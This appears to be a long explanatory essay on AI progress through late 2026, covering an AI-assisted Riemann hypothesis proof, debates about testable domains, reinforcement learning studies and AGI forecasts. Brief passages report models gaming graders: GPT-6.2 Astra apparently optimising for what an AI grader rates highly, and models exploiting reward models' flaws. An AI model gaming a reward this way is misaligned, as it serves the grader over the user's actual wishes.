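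The second result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. For a rule that moves points in the plane, the Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or squashes the area around each point. The rule that moves each point $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2,\ y)$ has a determinant of 1 everywhere, so it never squashes anything flat, and another polynomial rule undoes it by subtracting $y^2$ from the first coordinate. The conjecture was that a polynomial rule can always be undone by another polynomial rule if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes the counterexample, a rule in three dimensions that meets this condition but has no polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the model Claude Fable.

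*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted the result on a Sunday afternoon in July and that other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Checking a counterexample takes only a calculation, but finding one can be far harder because there are infinitely many polynomial rules to choose from. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found this one.

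The next result was a proof rather than a counterexample. A sceptic could say that a counterexample is a single object, which a model might find by clever search without developing any deep theory.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627, which is 129 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that such errors always stay small. If it is true, the error for primes up to $x$ is less than

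$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ above 2,657. For one million this comes to about 550. (Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis differently, as a claim about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero.) Many other theorems depend on it, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader claim about a family of similar functions. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind Mathlib, its main library of proved theorems, said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

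Alpöge mainly contributed the direction. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Alpöge says he combined two quite different ideas that had worked together in a toy problem, and guided Claude to a setting where they might work again. A chain of transformations called theta lifts took the place of repeated zeros.

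Claude supplied much of what followed, including ideas as well as details. Alpöge's example is the length of the chain of lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or 1,000 when $X$ is a million, which he thought would shock other mathematicians. He says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them comes from a machine-written summary.

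Claude did not do it alone, either. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and reports that Claude failed but came up with a new result about the zeta function along the way. The two attempts aren't directly comparable, because other things changed between them, including what mathematicians knew. Still, Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought it clear that Alpöge had played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in remarks reposted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

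Without Lean, nobody would have known whether to believe the result, because no person could have read 17 million lines. Reviewers also checked that the theorem proved was really the Riemann hypothesis, and they ran the proof through independent checkers. Lean very likely helped Claude write the proof too, because it reports an error wherever a formal proof has a gap. Mathlib supplied thousands of theorems that people had already written in Lean.

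The proof was partly recombination, since it extends Stepanov's method with tools from another part of number theory. But Tao had said in March, in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. By Alpöge's account, the proof made such a connection and also contained some mathematics of a new type. Being limited to recombination is also much less restrictive than it sounds. A thousand known techniques make about 166 million different sets of three, and people have tried very few of them. A system that could reliably find the useful sets would solve a great many new problems, even if none of its ideas were entirely new.

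### Three readings of the result

Marcus responded on 22 November with *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude! What does it mean?* He stressed the human guidance and the roles of Lean and its library. On this reading, the proof is a success for a team that included symbolic software, and doesn't show what a language model can do by itself. This is right about the proof but less convincing as a general rule, because the models that won gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad used no proof checker during the contest.

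Marcus made his more important argument months earlier in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, where he accused enthusiasts of assuming that a system that is great at one kind of mathematics must be great at everything. He thinks mathematics is a special case because software can verify the answers and developers can generate unlimited practice problems with answers that are guaranteed to be correct. The same is true of much programming, but nobody can check a military strategy that way. He cites IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then failed as a tool for treating cancer.

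Marcus also complained in a follow-up, *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, that OpenAI reported its successes without saying how many problems it had tried. There is now such a figure for one test, a set of 68 open problems posed by Erdős. Pixel Magazine reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, at up to $300 per attempt, while other models solved none. A 3% success rate is impressive on problems that had defeated mathematicians, but Astra still failed at 66 of them. OpenAI then published 706 results at once in October, again without the information needed to calculate a success rate.

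Later work undercut some of the doubts in that first post. It quotes Ernie Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus, as saying that translating human mathematics into strictly logical form did not seem close to being solved. By November, Alpöge and Claude had formalised a proof longer than all the Lean code that people had written.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including making better AI. He also responds to the suspicion that models had been solving whichever famous problems happened to suit them, noting that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the sign to watch for before a model solved it.

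Marcus and Yudkowsky both expect AI to do best where someone can test the answer, but they disagree about how much of what matters can be tested. AI research is only partly testable. A researcher can quickly measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but it is harder to judge whether a line of research is worth five years of work.

Understanding AI doesn't choose between them. It says the kind of intelligence that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that models could solve the hardest problems in those fields while struggling to plan a wedding.

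### Fields where answers are hard to check

Robotics gives some support to the broader view. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the general model GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top-rated system on RoboDojo, a robotics test, ahead of models built specially for robots. In one demonstration, it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. It paused for seconds at a time between movements, which makes it useless for most real work. Controlling robots is very different from writing proofs, so this is a real extension. But success is easy to check in robotics, since anybody can see whether a robot has picked up a block, so the result doesn't help to decide between Marcus and Yudkowsky.

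The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test, because part of the job was hard to check. A good proof convinces mathematicians that a statement is true and explains why, but Lean can only check that the proof is correct. Claude and Alpöge produced a correct proof but no readable account of it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all, and that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the released material "garbled". The proof was also longer than necessary. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half of one percent.

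Some of this was Alpöge's choice. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he admits that the code is "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up. He says he didn't want to publish a badly written explanation of such a problem, and that he couldn't have produced a readable one. A clear exposition may follow within months. So far, the model's contribution has been extraordinary where software could check it, but the parts that only a reader could check have been poor.

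Reports from users of GPT-6.2 Astra fit the same pattern. The media company Every had its 30-person team try the model on their own work, and none switched to it. They found it a step back for writing, and said its designs were good by default but never varied. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi quotes this verdict alongside praise from people who use the model for proofs and other hard technical problems. He adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, this is another example of Goodhart's law, which is less of a risk with proofs because a proof checker is almost impossible to fool.

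These are opinions from people who knew which model they were using, and they don't all agree. One user thought Astra wrote much more clearly than Claude, and another praised its "detailed incisive thoughts". Formal measurements are also mixed. On one of Artificial Analysis's tests of professional work, GPT-6 Astra rated about 80 points below its predecessor on a chess-style rating scale, which means it would win about 39% of direct comparisons. On another, which measures longer projects, it gained about as much as it lost on the first. None of these results comes close to the rise from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but they don't show that models have stopped improving either.

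Specialists could provide better evidence by judging a military plan, a legal strategy or a novel without knowing who had written it, as they did with MYCIN's prescriptions in 1979. That test took 800 verdicts, which is reasonable for a single evaluation, but the method would be far too slow to provide rewards for a model that learns from millions of attempts.

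## Can a language model learn from its own experience?

Because human judges are slow, developers often train language models on problems that software can mark. This makes the models much better at such problems, but researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or only makes a model use what it learned from text more reliably.

Whether a model can go on learning after release, when its weights are normally fixed, is a separate question.

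### Training on answers that software can mark

One common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. With $G$ answers and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the size of the push for answer $i$ is its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

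Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model answers 408, 398, 418 and 407. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers those in the other three. If two of the four had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

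GRPO reinforces a pointless remark in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem, but over many answers, useful steps appear more often in the correct ones. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and applies the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model.

DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes 10,400 training steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not score these answers with a reward model, because language models learn to exploit a reward model's flaws.

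The main test was the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when it answered each problem repeatedly and chose the most common answer. The average human competitor did much worse. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer and the score jumped, so some of the gain probably came from R1-Zero having enough space to finish its answers.

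### Was the ability already there?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, catches up if it gets enough attempts. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

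$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

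Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Luck explains little of this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

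Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern with a smaller model on 500 mathematics problems. The last column shows their remedy, which concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves:

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After GRPO | After selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
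| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that most of ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More practice can't raise that figure, but it makes the model favour its usual solutions and try fewer others. Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. Selective training had its best result on the 2025 AIME, where pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems.

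Even if reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, that may be most of what a useful system needs. A correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can identify it, and most jobs have no automatic checker. Whether an ability is "already in the base model" is also a matter of degree. AlphaZero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so with enough attempts it would have played a brilliant game by accident, but nobody would say it could already play chess. Yue and colleagues are aware of this, and used at most a couple of thousand attempts per problem.

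### What the training changes

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) examined these gains by comparing 20 published models with the models they had started from, on physics and mathematics. When answer length was tightly limited, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. With more room, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang generated more answers or read the solutions to check 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only five held up. However, the starting models had already learned to reason from stronger models, and nearly all the training was in mathematics, so the training may have had less to add.

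In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write its own answers but replaced a token whenever the trained model's first choice was different. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of what training had gained on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. This suggests that the base model could carry out most of the steps in a solution but often chose a wrong one. It doesn't show that the missing part was trivial, because the trained model was still needed to identify which tokens to replace.

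Programming agents show something similar. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the base model's median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Training turned some of these near misses into successes and cut the median number of steps per task from 150 to 98. These improvements would matter a great deal to an employer, whether or not they count as a new ability.

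### When training adds something new

Other experiments have taught models to solve problems they could not solve before. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported gains on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. Progress stopped after about 3,000 training steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted it in *BroRL* by drawing 512 answers to each question instead of 16. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 40% chance in 512. But when Yang tested a later ProRL model on physics at the answer length it was trained for, the whole gain came from finishing more answers. The puzzle result may therefore not extend to subjects the base model already knew well.

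Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles in which a factory sorts robots by the colours on a tape. The base model could not solve one family of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose quickly to almost 100%. Partial credit let the model learn before it could solve a whole puzzle, but people had to design tests that could measure its progress.

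In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled everything a model had seen, so they could observe what it had learned. They taught a small network to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time, for example by turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter, on problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. The network learned to combine steps and turn "bae" straight into "a". It solved problems that the base model had failed 1,024 times. In a similar test with logic circuits, an ordinary language model learned shortcuts that still worked when the variables had different names. It also used one shortcut that it had never needed in training.

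This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of known steps. But the problems were hard because of the space limit, so the base model might have solved many of them with more room. The network also learned few shortcuts if its pretraining data contained the right steps but never one after another.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of why these studies disagree. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the models had seen in pretraining, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points. Training on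 much harder problems didn't help in the same way. Reinforcement learning thus adds most on problems that a model often, but not always, fails to solve.

Several other results fit this account. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with up to five parts, but models that knew only the separate skills never learned to combine them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers went on to solve larger problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning straight after pretraining widened a model's range, but mostly sharpened existing abilities if the model had first studied worked solutions. That may be one reason Yang's models gained so little range.

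The edge can also move. Once a model has mastered 14 operations, its edge is a little further on, and developers can give it harder problems, much as AlphaZero met stronger opponents as it improved. Researchers don't yet know how far this can go. In *OMEGA* (2025), models kept scoring near zero on math problems that required a different kind of strategy, and Sun and colleagues also found such problems the hardest. These models were small by the standards of late 2026. The largest in Yang's study had 32 billion weights, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra because they don't have its base model.

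### Remembering after release

After release, a language model can keep what it learns in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. This works well for a short time. A user can define a new word or explain a company's filing system, and the model will apply it after a single example. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software running it kept its earlier reasoning in the context window.

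However, the context window fills up. Patel estimates that a person encounters 200 million tokens by adulthood, which is roughly 30,000 a day. A million-token window would hold about a month of that, and an agent that writes 50 tokens a second would fill it in less than six hours. The harness must then summarise or delete some of the text, and may lose a detail that matters later.

External memory gets round the size limit by letting the agent write notes in files or a database and search them when it needs them. This works well for facts such as a client's address, and people can read, correct or delete the notes. It works less well for skills. The experts behind XCON couldn't explain everything they knew, and an agent's notes on handling a difficult client may be just as incomplete. The agent also has to realise that it should search its notes, whereas a person who has been burned avoids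 a hot stove without looking anything up.

The remaining option is to change the weights. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both work this way, so weights can clearly hold skills that nobody could write down. But updating them from ordinary use is risky. Each update makes the developer's pre-release tests a little less reliable. If many customers share one model, a mistake or secret from one company could end up in answers to another. Updates may also erase some of what the model learned earlier.

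### Why new training overwrites old skills

A network stores many skills in the same weights. For example, a tiny network might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. It has been trained to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and both of its weights are 1. It is then trained only on a new example, in which the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, only the first weight affects the output, and training raises that weight from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

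Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right. Training doesn't find them because it no longer includes the old example, which would pull the second weight down. If training alternates between the two examples, it reaches 3 and −1. This remedy is called replay, and it works in large networks too, but the developer has to keep the old data and use computing power to train on it again. Another remedy penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for old skills, which leaves less freedom to learn new ones.

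*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) tested replay on a language model with a billion weights that was learning to write search patterns from descriptions. With replay, the share of correct answers that turned wrong between successive checkpoints fell from 8.85% to 6.65%, and final accuracy rose from about 69% to 84% for the same computing power. But the same amount of extra training on current examples brought accuracy to 81%, so most of the gain wasn't due to remembering. The experiment also tested forgetting only within a single task, which is much easier to prevent than forgetting over months of varied work.

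How a model learns also affects how much it forgets. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that reinforcement learning disturbed old skills less than training on other people's answers. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it usually needs a smaller change in behaviour. In January 2026 Shenfeld and other colleagues used this idea to help a model retain what it learns from its prompt. One copy of the model is given a worked example, while another tries the task without it. Training moves the second copy's word choices towards those of the first. A single model learned several skills one after another this way without losing the earlier ones.

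This is one of the more promising results on continual learning, because it combines quick learning in context with lasting storage in the weights. It also works on language models as they are. But somebody still had to supply good examples, and the model learned only a few skills in sequence, far fewer than a career requires. A model learning in a real job would have to decide for itself which experiences to keep, and some of them would be misleading. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, wants its agents to learn without storing old data at all, which is considerably harder.

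### How much language does it take?

Transformer describes the goal of many AI researchers as a system that can learn from experience and doesn't need much of it. Language models need an enormous amount. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on as little text as a child gets, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. A model that trains on 30 trillion tokens reads about 22 trillion words, at least 260,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

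This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, while the child also has eyes, hands and people who answer questions. A more useful test is to train a model on only a child's share of text. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests of grammar and basic language understanding. The best models went over the same text many times, however, and a 12-year-old can do a lot that those tests didn't cover.

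In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how far extra computing power can make up for a shortage of text. They trained models on 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel's adult has encountered. Repeating the text and enlarging the network eventually made the model memorise instead of learn. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped further. They estimate that the combination could match ordinary training on about five times as much text. That is a large improvement for a developer who is running out of data, but it is small compared with the gap between models and people, since 30 trillion tokens is 150,000 times what Patel's adult has encountered.

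Reinforcement learning is inefficient too. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers covered roughly 200,000 questions, far more questions than any human competitor practises on before the AIME. This is practical when a program can mark the answers in seconds, but a new manager can't attempt the same reorganisation thousands of times.

### Results that would favour each side

The clearest evidence for Sutton's view would be a system that started without human text and became competent at many unrelated tasks, including some that people normally learn from books. His case would also be stronger if much larger training runs kept failing to take language models more than slightly beyond what pretraining had covered, or if models that updated their weights while in use kept losing old skills whatever developers tried. Neither failure would prove that starting from experience works, because Sutton's own design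 also needs a network that can learn for years without forgetting.

Evidence that the edge keeps moving would favour building on language models, especially if the models learned new kinds of strategy and not just longer chains of familiar steps. The best test of learning after release would be to give two copies of one model the same office job for a year, with one copy only keeping notes and the other also updating its weights. If the copy with only notes improved as much as a human recruit, the current approach would be enough for that job. If only the copy with changing weights did, language models would need to keep updating their weights after release, which developers could add without starting again. If neither improved much after the first month, Sutton's criticism of language models would look much stronger.

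## What each side predicted, and what researchers believe now

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). People who doubt language models have since quoted the figure, often as if the respondents had rejected language models themselves.

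The question was broader than that. It asked about scaling up every current approach, which most people would take to mean adding data and computing power rather than new ideas. Even Hassabis, who expects large models to be part of AGI, could have answered "unlikely" without contradicting himself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates the question of whether scaling will keep improving models from the question of whether those improvements would ever amount to general intelligence. The survey wording combines the two, although a researcher can easily answer yes to the first and no to the second.

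The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% did research in companies, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the question on AGI, the 76% would be about 200 people.

The answers also predate most of the evidence that matters now. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, though it is hard to say how anyone would count techniques. Four months later, two language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad without a symbolic engine.

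The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey, from April and May 2026, that asked when AGI would arrive instead of how. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did come, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

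The same experts were too cautious about the near future. They predicted the longest software task an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median guess was 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed on 11 May. OpenAI announced the unit distance result nine days later, so the experts answered before that result and the mathematical discoveries that followed.

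Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. They used a different definition, which probably explains some of the gap.

### How earlier predictions turned out

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
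| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Wrong about the date |
| July 2020 | Elon Musk | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | Wrong |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun | Language models will never learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus | Deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" | Mostly wrong |
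| January 2025 | Yann LeCun | Within five years nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Open, but looking doubtful |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong, except perhaps at Anthropic |
| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman | "Much better models coming this year" | Right |

In 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when you push the table, because everybody already knows. He wrongly concluded that even a "GPT-5000" was "never going to learn about this". Within about a year, text-only models were answering such questions correctly, evidently because they had inferred the obvious facts from the less obvious ones that people do write down. LeCun's more cautious claim, that scaling alone won't be enough, hasn't been disproved, but no leading laboratory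 is really testing it any more.

In the *Nautilus* essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that the field needed hybrid systems. A year later GPT-4 was far better at reasoning than anything he had seen, so the title was wrong. He still deserves credit, because models do still make up facts and companies did add search and code interpreters. He could also point to the later plateau in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but that began after the large improvement he had failed to expect.

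Marcus's offer of a bet was a much more useful prediction than the one about a wall, because everybody can see in advance what would count. In 2022 he challenged Musk to wager $100,000 on whether AI would manage at least three of five tasks by 2029: explain a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Musk did not take it up. Marcus could well have lost. Current models can probably pass the test on novels, and they have made enormous progress on proofs, though cooking seems likely to remain beyond AI for a while.

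Chollet's prediction is harder to judge. In 2024 he told Patel that language models were a dead end for AGI (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He was right about the models of the day, which did badly on his puzzles, but a language model with more training and better memory eventually solved them. If that system still counts as a language model, the approach has progressed far beyond where he expected it to stop; if it doesn't, he may have been right, but almost nobody still pursues the approach he criticized.

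On the other side, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing "90% of the code", without mentioning his own company. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and that people had read too much into the forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, still judged the forecast "clearly wrong". That seems fair given Amodei's wording, though he was much closer than someone who thought AI would never write most code anywhere.

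Most predicted dates for AGI itself have slipped or been too vague to be proved wrong. *Every AI Company Promises AGI Is Coming Soon* (Alfaro, 2025) reports that Musk moved his forecast from 2025 to 2026. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei's view that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which would not be wrong if it came later. His more recent forecast is more precise. He gives a 90% chance that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre will exist within ten years.

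Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". About fourteen months later, he said he would bet that there was another new architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer had been. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus calls this a significant retreat. That slightly overstates the change, because Altman said that a better architecture probably exists but didn't say that AGI is impossible without one.

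Critics have been least accurate when they said language models could never do a particular task, and supporters when they predicted a date. Both kinds of claim deserve distrust, but the critics' errors are more relevant here. When a language model does a supposedly impossible task, that removes one of the arguments that language models aren't the path to general intelligence, while a forecast that was two years early is only weak evidence about whether they are.

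### Forecasts from late 2026

Patel has changed his mind about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In June 2025 he called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" and guessed that AI would not learn on the job as well as a person until about 2032. By October 2026, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he was saying that systems matching people "across all cognitive domains" were a couple of years away. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes the interview. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that in an essay on 13 November he predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

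The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel also expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, "and possibly only a couple of months" (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). This matters for his old objection, because a system that good at research might solve continual learning itself. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He told Cowen about somebody at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, based on inside information that the person wouldn't describe and that nobody outside the company can assess.

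Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two men disagree less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest, because matching experts is easier than automating everything. A 20% chance within about two years is also high for the cautious side of a debate. Erdil's later date doesn't imply that a different method is needed, since language models could still be central to the systems that achieve full automation.

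daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us*, dated 15 September 2026, reports that John Schulman, who helped create ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks chat was the wrong frame because skill at conversation and general intelligence are different things. The article doesn't quote him directly, so its headline may be stronger than what he said. Four days earlier, Patel published a discussion with Schulman and two other researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's Chinese report on that discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman expects AI to surpass top experts in all cognitive work on a computer within perhaps three to four years. Someone who expects that has probably not switched sides or concluded that the field spent years on a useless technology. The most natural reading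 is that he objects to training models mainly to be pleasant in conversation, which is only one stage of training.

Schulman does have doubts. He described a cycle in which each new model amazes people but comes to seem dull after some use, and he thinks this could repeat more often than people expect because models still lack judgement in research. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, raised the more basic worry that reaching AGI may take a new kind of learning system, which today's models may be unable to invent. His example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI turned to predicting the next token of a huge body of text. O'Neill sees that as a leap of intuition, and nobody knows whether an AI could make a similar one.

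### Who gains from confidence, and who from doubt

Fortune noted that forecasts of AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on chips and power. A chief executive who is raising money has an obvious reason to say AGI is close. In a talk quoted by R&D World, Marcus calls this spending "literally a trillion dollar bet". TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the AAAI panel, called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced".

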